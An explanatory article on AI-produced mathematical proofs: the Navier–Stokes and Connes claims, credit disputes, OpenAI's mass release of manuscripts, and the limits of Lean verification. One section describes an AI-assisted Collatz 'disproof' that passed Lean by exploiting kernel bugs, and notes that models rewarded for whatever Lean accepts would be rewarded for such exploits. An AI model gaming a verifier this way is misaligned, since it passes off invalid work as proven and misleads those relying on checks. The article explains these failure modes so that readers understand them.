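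Miller thinks that OpenAI surely trained its models on the paper. That is likely, since the preprint had been online for ten years, but it doesn't show that the model used it. He also reports that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the paper first. OpenAI's staff could have run the same search, which makes the missing citation harder to excuse, but the search result isn't evidence of how the model got the idea.

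*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (Mossel, 2026) argues that outsiders can hardly tell whether a model reasoned or plagiarized while its training data and the record of its work stay hidden. OpenAI released only an account of how the model found each proof, which the model wrote afterwards from its unpublished working. That working could show that the model recalled a known result, for instance if it named Cohn and Miller. If it did not mention them, the model could still have either absorbed their work in training or rediscovered it. The same two explanations remain possible for Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1089.

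A controlled experiment could separate those two. A company would train two copies of a model, one without the 2016 paper and everything based on it, and give both the problem many times. If both found the step equally often, the paper was unnecessary. If only the copy trained on the paper found it, absorption would be the better explanation. This would be expensive, and only a company with its own large models could do it. Shared oddities are easier evidence to get, and they are useful because people working independently rarely make the same unusual mistake.

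Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to get solutions to five of the ten problems within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. According to Zvi, Alpöge thought the two companies' models had found essentially the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture. On the other four, the different arguments make it less likely that both models were following one published proof. The match on Ehrhart's conjecture could come from a shared source, or there may be only one natural way to prove it. Sphere packing was not among the five, so the test doesn't help with Miller's case.

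### An error in the text of Chapter 6

Chapter 6 of the paper is about games in which a referee questions two players who share entangled particles but cannot talk to each other. If their best chance of winning one game is 80%, their best chance of winning twenty separate games is about 1%. But if the referee asks all the questions at once, each player can base every answer on all twenty questions, and the chance of winning every game might fall much more slowly as games are added. The model proved that it still falls exponentially.

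Henry Yuen had proved a weaker rate of decline in 2016. He wrote that the new proof starts where his paper left off and uses techniques that specialists in other fields probably know. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and made little progress. He disliked the write-up, which explains routine material at length and then introduces the crucial step as if it were obvious.

The printed proof of one lemma in this chapter also had a condition the wrong way round. The proof was invalid as written, but reversing the condition repaired it, and the theorem still held. Lean checks only the formal proof, so it cannot catch an error that appears only in the printed version.

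### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

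A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and it has no finite value at time 1. In a fluid, viscosity works against such growth by smoothing the motion.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth external force. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches out. Its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. This settles two of the four versions of the official problem, C and D. Awan's *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) points out that the proof leaves open whether a singularity can form without an external force.

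Allowing a force gives the mathematician more freedom, because you can put almost any flow into the equations and call whatever is left over the force. But the leftover usually becomes infinite along with the flow. In OpenAI's solution, the separate terms become enormous near the singularity but cancel so precisely that the remainder is smooth, as 1,000,003 − 1,000,000 leaves only 3.

The group of about 10,000 agents finished its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem.

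People directed the effort more than they had for the unit distance problem. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results, which would mean the staff supplied direction but no mathematics.

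### The human work behind the proof

The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they departed from the usual approach, which relied on computer simulations. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that need no computer. By 2023 the pair had proved that a version of the Euler equations develops singularities when the force is allowed to be rough.

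They build the flow by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution, in what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade". Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the total force may not be smooth, just as infinitely many smooth waves can add up to a jagged curve. The Millennium problem requires a smooth force, so the missing step was to find a cascade whose total force is smooth. AI systems helped two separate teams do this.

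The other team was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge. They worked with several models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published the proof about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, in a write-up Buckmaster called "AI slop". He said word of their progress had leaked and they had to hurry.

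Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, but the main text of OpenAI's announcement names neither of them. The overall plan of the proof therefore comes from published work by humans. The cancellation that makes the force smooth is the most likely part to contain a new technique, but specialists will need time to establish how much of it is new.

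### The dispute over credit

OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had not solved a Millennium problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. At a press briefing, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the result. According to Scientific American, he said the model solved the Euler problem by entirely different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

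The similarity alone can't settle the dispute, because both teams built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour contained no mathematics, but it encouraged OpenAI to try the Millennium problems when it did.

A more serious possibility was that the model had learned from the pair's unpublished drafts, which Buckmaster had put into Codex. He said he didn't know whether it had. OpenAI first said that nobody had accessed specific user data, but that it could not rule out that data with the names removed had helped to improve its models. According to Awan, it later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period includes August, when the pair had their Euler proof checked, but not the earlier months of the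 project, which had been running for most of a year. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's system used their work, but outsiders cannot confirm the denial because the relevant records belong to OpenAI.

OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force and claimed Navier–Stokes for itself. It said it had offered a joint announcement, while Buckmaster said one proposal was for him to write the paper presenting OpenAI's result. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking and attribution. Terence Tao warned that mathematicians may now have an incentive to stop sharing promising research directions (quoted in Willison, 2026). If they do, it will be even harder to trace which ideas in an AI proof came from people.

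## What a Lean check guarantees: the false Collatz disproof and the Connes dispute

OpenAI released Lean versions of its ten August results and of its Navier–Stokes proof, and other companies do the same for many of their proofs. But in the summer of 2026, Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. A few days later, a critic argued that one of OpenAI's ten Lean proofs did not establish what the company claimed. To judge either case, you need to know what Lean checks and what people must check themselves.

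### From a definition to an accepted proof

Suppose we want Lean to confirm that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. Someone writes a definition: n is even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k.
2. Someone writes the statement: for all m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even.
3. A person or a program supplies a proof term, which is code that turns evidence for the assumptions into evidence for the conclusion. Here it takes the k for m and the l for n, and returns k + l with a calculation showing that m + n = (k + l) + (k + l). For 6 = 3 + 3 and 10 = 5 + 5 it returns 8, and 16 is 8 + 8.
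4. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, checks that the term works for all m and n. If any part doesn't fit, it rejects the proof.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They build them with tactics, which are commands such as "simplify". *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a university course text from Peano Lab, explains that tactics only propose a proof, which the kernel then accepts or rejects. A tactic may therefore be faulty, or an AI model may guess wildly, without either one deciding whether the proof is valid.

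Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones, which treat statements that imply each other as equal, let you pick an element from any non-empty collection, and let you treat equivalent objects as one. An extra axiom appears in the list if the proof is unfinished and contains the placeholder "sorry", or if it uses native_decide, a shortcut that relies on compiled code for a calculation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of a true theorem. Lean accepted the proof in September, but the list of axioms had a fourth entry, from native_decide, so a careful reader could see that the proof also relied on Lean's compiler.

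Other programs can check the same proof term. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. If one kernel accepts a proof and another rejects it, at least one has a bug.

A Lean file can also contain programs that run during the check and interfere with it. Rute (May 2025) argued on Lean's forum that people needed a checker they could safely use on AI-generated proofs. Lean's developers now recommend a tool called comparator. You write the statement you want proved in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submission proves exactly this statement using only permitted axioms. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026), which translated a known proof into Lean, had comparator run nanoda as well.

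### What still has to be trusted

| What you trust | What happens if it is wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The statement and its definitions | Lean proves a different theorem | Someone who knows the subject reads them |
| The axioms | The proof assumes something false or unproved | Ask Lean for the list |
| The kernel | Lean accepts an invalid proof | Run an independent kernel |
| The Lean session that ran the file | Code in the file interferes with the check | Run comparator |

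Software can do most of the checking in the last three rows, but a person has to check the first row because Lean has no access to what the author meant.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction can't give a negative result, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The statement "n − 1 is less than n for every n" is therefore false in Lean, because it fails at n = 0. Someone who tried to prove it would get stuck and notice the problem. It is more dangerous when a statement that should be false becomes provable. "There is a number n with n − 1 = n" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean accepts a proof of it with n = 0. Both problems can be avoided by using the integers, where 0 − 1 is −1, or by adding the assumption that n is at least 1.

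A definition can be wrong in the same way. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "there is a k with n = k", every number would be even. Lean would still accept the theorem about sums, but it would also accept a proof that 7 is even.

A statement can also be vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies its assumptions. Lean accepts "every natural number below 0 is prime" because no such numbers exist. In a long theorem, a contradiction between two assumptions may be much harder to spot. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想*, a Chinese news report, mentions an audit of five common Lean test sets that produced 4,833 findings, including vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. All of this material had passed Lean's check.

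### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) adds that Lean listed no axioms for the proof and that nanoda, a separate proof checker, also accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of "False", Lean's name for a statement that can never hold.

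Any statement follows from a contradiction. If 0 = 1, for example, then n = n × 1 = n × 0 = 0 for any number n, so all numbers are equal and every equation holds. The supposed disproof therefore contained no information about the Collatz conjecture, and someone could have used the same bug to "prove" that the conjecture is true.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the bug in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define new kinds of data, such as lists or trees, and can nest one kind inside another. A definition may take a parameter that it never uses. When the kernel processed certain nested definitions, it rewrote them in a simpler form and dropped the unused parameter before checking what was in it. Someone could put a badly formed expression there and use it to prove a contradiction.

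Lean's normal front end would have caught the bad expression, but a program inside the file bypassed it by sending the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura stresses that the logical rules were sound and that the kernel had failed to apply one of them.

The developers proposed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report and included it in Lean 4.32.2, dated the same day. Most of the other checkers offered less protection than you might expect.

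| Checker | Effect of the bug | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the fix | Accepted the false proof | It never checked the hidden expression |
| comparator on its own | Could be fooled | The bug also worked through it |
| lean4lean | Affected | Its code for such definitions was a port of the official kernel's |
| nanoda, a week-old version | Accepted the false proof | It had a different bug |
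| nanoda, current version | Not affected | Its own bug was already fixed |

The two bugs were unrelated. Nanoda did inspect the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it failed to check one name inside it. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before the report on Lean's kernel. The false proof used an expression that exploited both bugs. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. So nobody knows whether the model retrieved part of its method or found it independently.

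Brossard concludes that a second checker was not enough against this flaw. De Moura thinks independent checking still works, because the proof relied on two separate bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. His advice is sensible, but two checkers give less assurance against a deliberate search than against accidents. Programs with rare, unrelated bugs will seldom both fail on the same honest proof, but a search can look for an expression that exploits bugs in both.

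People found more such bugs around the same time. Patrick Hulin had found another with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's release note (2026) records a fix on 22 July. That bug did not affect comparator. According to Lean's release notes, a later release added a test based on an exploit that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had submitted. De Moura expects more because, as Brossard quotes him, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Such bugs also matter for training, because a developer who rewards a model for whatever Lean accepts will reward an exploit as much as a proof.

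Other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had similar bugs, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. The Collatz claim was certain to attract scrutiny, but an exploit inside a minor lemma would not arouse the same suspicion. When Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked Lean's forum about an earlier claim to have proved the conjecture, the first person to reply doubted that 140 lines could be enough.

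Kernel bugs may still be the smaller danger. In an older mailing-list discussion started by Matthias Schmalz, Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge wrote that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. The objection to OpenAI's work on Connes's conjecture is about the latter kind of problem.

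### What Connes conjectured

A group is a collection of operations that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. From any group G, mathematicians can build an algebra called the group von Neumann algebra, L(G). It consists roughly of weighted sums of the group's elements, including some infinite sums. The question is whether you can recover the group from the algebra.

The same elements can often form different groups. For example, the four two-digit binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11 form one group if you add them with carrying and keep the last two digits, so 01 + 01 = 10. They form another if you add each digit separately without carrying, so 01 + 01 = 00. The groups are different because only in the second does every element added to itself give 00.

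Their algebras are nevertheless the same. In the first group, four copies of 01 add up to 00, so in the algebra 01 behaves like a number whose fourth power is 1, which can be 1, i, −1 or −i. In the second group, 01 and 10 each behave like a number whose square is 1, so each can be 1 or −1, which again gives four possibilities. An element of either algebra amounts to a list of four complex numbers, one for each possibility, and you add and multiply the lists entry by entry. So you can't tell from the algebra whether the original addition used carrying.

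In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this loss of information cannot happen if a group meets two conditions.

- The group is ICC: it is infinite, and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group.
- The group has Kazhdan's property (T). This concerns the ways a group can act on a space by rotations, even a space with infinitely many dimensions. There must be a finite set of group elements and a threshold such that, whenever those elements all move some vector of length 1 by less than the threshold, the whole group leaves some non-zero vector fixed.

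The integers fail both conditions. Their addition is commutative, so each integer has only one conjugate. They can also act on a plane by rotating it through a tiny angle, which barely moves vectors of length 1 but fixes none of them.

To refute the conjecture, you need two different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. OpenAI announced a disproof on 1 August. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* gives the full result, an infinite family of such groups, all different.

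Zhou (2026) explains why the construction works in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*. Each group combines a commutative part D with a second group H that acts on it. D affects the algebra only through a space of possible values, like the four possibilities above, and through how H moves the points of that space. OpenAI keeps H fixed and changes D. In one version, adding any element of D to itself gives zero, while in the other, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together, as with carrying. H has no elements of finite order, so the complete groups differ in the same way.

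### Nielsen's objection

The next day J. L. Nielsen, of the University of Kansas, published a paper calling the disproof invalid. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) on 13 September quotes its abstract, which ends, "The conjecture remains open." Nielsen had traced the argument through 37,000 lines of Lean. According to 梦晨, he matched each mathematical object to its place in the code, from the first group at line 13,700 to the main theorem at line 36,954.

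Nielsen argues that one of the groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). His argument about ICC concerns central elements, which commute with every element of the group. If z is central, then hzh⁻¹ = z for every h, so z is its own only conjugate, and an ICC group cannot contain such an element besides the identity. Nielsen says that OpenAI's lemmas about conjugates apply to objects obtained by a duality transformation, not to the original group with its central elements. He adds that whether the lemmas cover every element depends on how two parts of the code fit together. He also wrote his objections in Lean, using the repaired version 4.32.2.

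He offers three possible explanations for why Lean accepted the proof anyway:

1. The code's definition of property (T) may differ from Kazhdan's.
2. The proof may cover only part of the group, although the theorem claims it for the whole group.
3. The group in the code may differ from the one in OpenAI's written explanation.

The kernel is designed to prevent the kind of error in the second explanation. If the theorem says that a particular group is ICC, the kernel accepts only a proof that covers every element of the group. The third would be an error in the written explanation, but it would not save the conjecture, because any pair of groups that meets the conditions refutes it. The remaining possibility is the first explanation, or a similar fault in another definition. In 梦晨's account, Nielsen raises this possibility but does not identify a wrong definition.

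His own Lean proofs don't settle the matter either. They show that a group he defined fails the conditions, which matters only if it is the group in OpenAI's code. If the groups and definitions matched, the two sets of proofs would contradict each other, so anyone could combine them into a proof of "False", and the fault would be in the kernel.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that OpenAI's files specified Lean 4.32.0, which predates both July fixes. That doesn't suggest that the files exploit either bug, but they deserve a recheck with current versions of Lean and nanoda, which would remove the doubt.

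### Counterexamples that do not use OpenAI's code

Zhou had a draft of a different counterexample by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's paper acknowledges that his work was independent. He keeps D and H fixed and changes only how H acts on D. The two actions look different in D, but they become the same once you relabel the points of the space of values using a quadratic formula. The relabelling preserves volume but not addition. The algebra depends only on volume and the action of H, so it is the same for both groups.

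Zhou worked independently of OpenAI's project but used its models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex and a research system called Danus found most of the construction under his guidance, and he then revised and checked the argument. Lean checked selected parts. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formalised mathematics, also lists a conditional formalisation of his counterexample, which takes some results as assumptions.

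An unsigned paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives an example that is easier to examine by hand. Each element of its first group is a pair (v, g), where v is a list of four whole numbers and g is a 4 × 4 matrix of whole numbers that preserves a certain form. In the second group, some entries of v are shifted by a half, depending on g. The paper checks the conditions as follows.

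1. Both groups are ICC. If g reverses every sign, for instance, conjugating (v, g) by a shift m gives (v + 2m, g), and there are infinitely many choices of m. The paper treats the other elements separately.
2. The first group is a textbook example of property (T). The two groups share a subgroup that makes up a finite fraction of each, and property (T) passes through such a subgroup from one group to the other.
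3. The groups are different. The first contains a copy of the matrix group that meets the shifts only in the identity, and the second contains no such copy.
4. Their algebras are the same. The half-shifts prevent the groups from matching, but inside the algebra suitable functions can undo their effect.

The conjecture is therefore false, and Nielsen's conclusion that it remains open is wrong. These examples do not apply to the narrower version that Cyril Houdayer formulated in 2023 for groups called higher rank lattices.

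There is less evidence for OpenAI's stronger theorem, which covers an infinite family of groups. Zhou describes these groups as ICC with property (T), which contradicts Nielsen. Sienicki and Sienicki found one specialist assessment of the chapter, which judged the main construction sound and raised mostly points of notation and explanation. Their audit does not discuss Nielsen, and they helped to organise the reviews it covers. OpenAI's announcement came out the day before Nielsen's paper, so it contains no reply to him. On this evidence, Nielsen's objection does not stand, because it does not identify any definition in OpenAI's code that differs from its intended meaning.

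### Errors that Lean removes and errors it moves

Lean would have stopped some of the failures in First Proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof about shareholders cited papers for two lemmas that weren't in them. In Lean, each lemma would have needed a proof or shown up as an open assumption. The kernel also rejects proofs that contain sign errors, miss cases or apply theorems outside their conditions.

A Lean check can't detect that a proof answers an easier question than the one asked. In February, some models proved the easy version of Paul Nelson's problem, in which the function W may change from case to case. Lean would accept that proof if the file stated the easy version, just as it accepted Aristotle's first, partial solution to Erdős problem 728.

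Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the theorem in the Lean file, the theorem in the paper and the achievement a company advertises. OpenAI's latest release, six papers dated 4 December 2026, shows why the first two need comparing. The papers are about spaces with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, which needs separate checking.

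Authors can make the comparison much easier. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) has a table that matches its theorems to the Lean code and a list of what the code leaves out. It also notes that one formal definition requires at least 7 connections at each point of a network, where the paper requires 5. The difference is harmless because every random network in the paper exceeds both minimums.

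Definitions can be tested too. For property (T), someone could prove in Lean that the integers fail the formal definition and that a standard example satisfies it. Such tests cannot guarantee that a definition is right, but they catch many wrong ones and take far less work than reading 37,000 lines.

Human readers also need accurate copies of what they are checking. Chapter 6 of OpenAI's August paper states a condition on the probability of losing a game, which it writes as a symbol with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers objected that the condition was the wrong way round. They withdrew the objection once they looked at the typeset page.

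## Three of 722 manuscripts withdrawn in a day: OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and within a day it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error. Nine mathematicians had checked the unit distance proof together, but no group of readers could check hundreds of papers that closely. The release also included a count of the problems the model had tried, which was missing for the unit distance proof and the ten August results.

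### An unreleased model and 372 families of results

All the manuscripts came from a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. The company's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* says the model's training began on 28 August and credits it with the Navier–Stokes solution. By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but OpenAI gave no details of them until October.

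| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Families of results | 372 |
| Manuscripts released on 6 October | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after the withdrawals | 719 |
| Main results with a Lean proof | 300 |

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) notes that the figure of 4,000 comes from OpenAI. A family is a group of manuscripts on the same problem or closely related ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection from the release, lists 40 families (73 papers) in theoretical computer science and 37 families (50 papers) in combinatorics.

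One combinatorics paper proves that you cannot colour the plane with five colours so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Another paper reduces the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers to about n to the power 9/4. The school method takes about n³ steps, so for n = 10,000 the new method would take about a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

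*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples like the one for unit distances. The rest prove or disprove general statements in other ways, so the model's successes go well beyond finding counterexamples.

Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The Navier–Stokes proof, by contrast, had taken about 10,000 agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this much computing would cost between $100 and $1,000.

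OpenAI says that at least one result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computing. The result is a 199-page manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2. The manuscript proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

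The amount of checking also varied. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, reports 300 Lean proofs, about 42% of the 719 remaining manuscripts. OpenAI warned in its description of the collection that some results without a Lean proof "could have issues".

Even for the 300, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed those matches. The check is easier for some results, such as the zeta theorem, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake.

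### The sign error and the papers that depended on it

The three withdrawn manuscripts were about the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems. The conjecture concerns shapes of any dimension defined by polynomial equations. Such a shape can contain smaller ones also defined by polynomials, as a surface can contain a curve. Topologists give each smaller shape a class, which records how it wraps around the holes of the larger one.

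Many classes do not come from a polynomial shape at all. William Hodge found a test, using calculus, that every class from a polynomial shape passes. His conjecture is that the test has no false positives: any class that passes comes from some combination of polynomial shapes. (The classes in question must have rational coefficients, and so may the combination.)

One withdrawn manuscript is titled *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*. Abelian varieties are higher-dimensional relatives of the surface of a doughnut. In 1977 André Weil pointed out classes on some of them that pass Hodge's test, but nobody knew which smaller shapes these classes might come from. The manuscript claimed to settle the question for one type of eight-dimensional abelian variety.

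The argument needed a certain count to be zero, but it used +1 for a sign that should have been −1. With the correct sign, the count is not zero. As a made-up example, suppose a count has two contributions of size 3, and a sign s decides how the second one enters, so that the total is 3 − 3s. The total is 0 when s is +1 but 6 when s is −1, so correcting the sign from +1 to −1 means that any step requiring a total of zero is no longer justified.

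The other two manuscripts were about the Hodge conjecture for K3 surfaces, a class that includes the smooth surfaces defined by degree-four equations in three-dimensional projective space. For a single K3 surface, the conjecture follows from a theorem Solomon Lefschetz proved in 1924, so the open questions concern products of these surfaces. In 1967, Michio Kuga and Ichirō Satake showed how to attach an abelian variety to a K3 surface, which is one way to apply theorems about abelian varieties to K3 surfaces. Both K3 manuscripts used the faulty construction, so their proofs failed too.

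| Part of the chain | What it needed | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The count | A sign of +1 | The sign is −1, and the count is not zero |
| The construction on abelian eightfolds | A count of zero | It has no valid proof |
| Two manuscripts on K3 surfaces | The construction | Neither has a valid proof |

OpenAI withdrew the proofs, but the error does not show that any of the theorems is false. The theorems are open questions again, and someone may repair the construction or find another proof. Leech and colleagues counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. Those manuscripts stayed in the collection.

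Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. The sign error is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the argument, because people make such errors both when they work something out themselves and when they combine formulas from papers with different sign conventions.

### Withdrawal, retraction and the gap in Wiles's proof

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a public preprint server, before a journal reviews them. An author who finds a fatal error can withdraw a paper by adding a new version that gives the reason. The earlier versions stay online, so readers can see what the author claimed and may be able to reuse the parts that are correct.

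When a journal retracts a peer-reviewed article, its editors publish a notice telling readers not to rely on it, and the article normally stays online with a label. If the authors can repair the error, mathematics journals usually print a correction instead. Journals may also retract articles for misconduct, so "retraction" sounds like an accusation in a way that "withdrawal" does not.

In practice, people mix the terms "retracted" and "withdrawn". *A Rigorous Framework for the Hodge Conjecture* (2025), an unrelated preprint on a Cambridge University Press site, is labeled "RETRACTED" although it had not been peer reviewed there. OpenAI's three manuscripts were also preprints, and the company said it had withdrawn them. It announced this in a public revision history, which serves much the same purpose as arXiv's list of versions. The main difference is that OpenAI controls its repository,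 whereas an arXiv author cannot delete an earlier version.

Human proofs of famous theorems have failed in the same way. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. That summer Nicholas Katz, one of six referees, asked about a step that Wiles found he could not justify. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a certain group, and his method did not supply it.

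Wiles had not made the manuscript public, so he had no preprint to withdraw. In December he told colleagues that part of the argument was incomplete. He kept working on it, joined by his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he found a way around the gap by returning to an approach he had given up. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the full proof in two papers in 1995.

That proof also depended on a chain of results. Ken Ribet had shown in the 1980s that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a statement about elliptic curves, and the gap was in Wiles's proof of enough of that statement to imply the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem was unproved again for a year, but Ribet's theorem and much of Wiles's work remained sound. Anyone who took the gap as evidence against Fermat's Last Theorem would have been wrong, and the same caution applies to the three Hodge theorems.

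Wiles understood his own proof, so Katz could write to him about a doubtful line, but for many of OpenAI's manuscripts there may be no such person. The mathematical community also could not check the whole release as closely as it checked Wiles's proof, because six referees for each of the 722 manuscripts would have to write 4,332 reports.

### Why 3 in 722 is a floor

OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts after one day, so at least 0.4% had a fatal error. An error rate of 0.4% would be remarkably low for new research, but the true rate may be higher. Some of the other 719 manuscripts have complete Lean proofs, but perhaps no specialist had read some of the rest, which may remain in the collection only because nobody has found their mistakes. The true rate therefore can't be estimated from the withdrawals alone.

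The figure also combines manuscripts with and without Lean proofs. If the 300 results with Lean proofs are correct, any fatal errors must be among the other 422 manuscripts, and the rate of fatal errors in that group is at least 3 in 422, or 0.7%. Adding the 14 repaired proofs gives 17 manuscripts with known problems, or at least 2.4% of the whole release. Some of these problems may be less serious, since a proof that needed repair may have had only a small gap.

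One wrong sign caused all three withdrawals on the first day, so the number of withdrawn papers overstates the number of independent errors. If the K3 results had been in the same manuscript as the eightfolds theorem, the same mistake would have led to only one withdrawal.

A proper estimate of the error rate would need a random sample. Suppose specialists chose 60 of the unformalised manuscripts at random, read every line and found no fatal errors. If 5% of all the unformalised manuscripts had fatal errors, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The specialists could then be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5%. Even this modest conclusion would require them to read 60 research papers closely, some of them very long.

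Two independent teams could also estimate how many faulty manuscripts remain undetected. Suppose one team finds 10 and the other finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 10, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all faulty manuscripts, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 14 different ones, so about 6 would be left. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as subtle errors in a specialised field tend to be.

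The release contains other chains. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers. It claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the release, and nobody had confirmed either by 10 October. If each of the three arguments had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

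Four other manuscripts in the release cite the zeta function paper. They are less likely to inherit an error from it, because it has a Lean proof and another group has repeated the check. Formalising results that other papers depend on would therefore remove more risk than formalising the same number of isolated results.

### Why 372 in 4,000 is not a clean success rate

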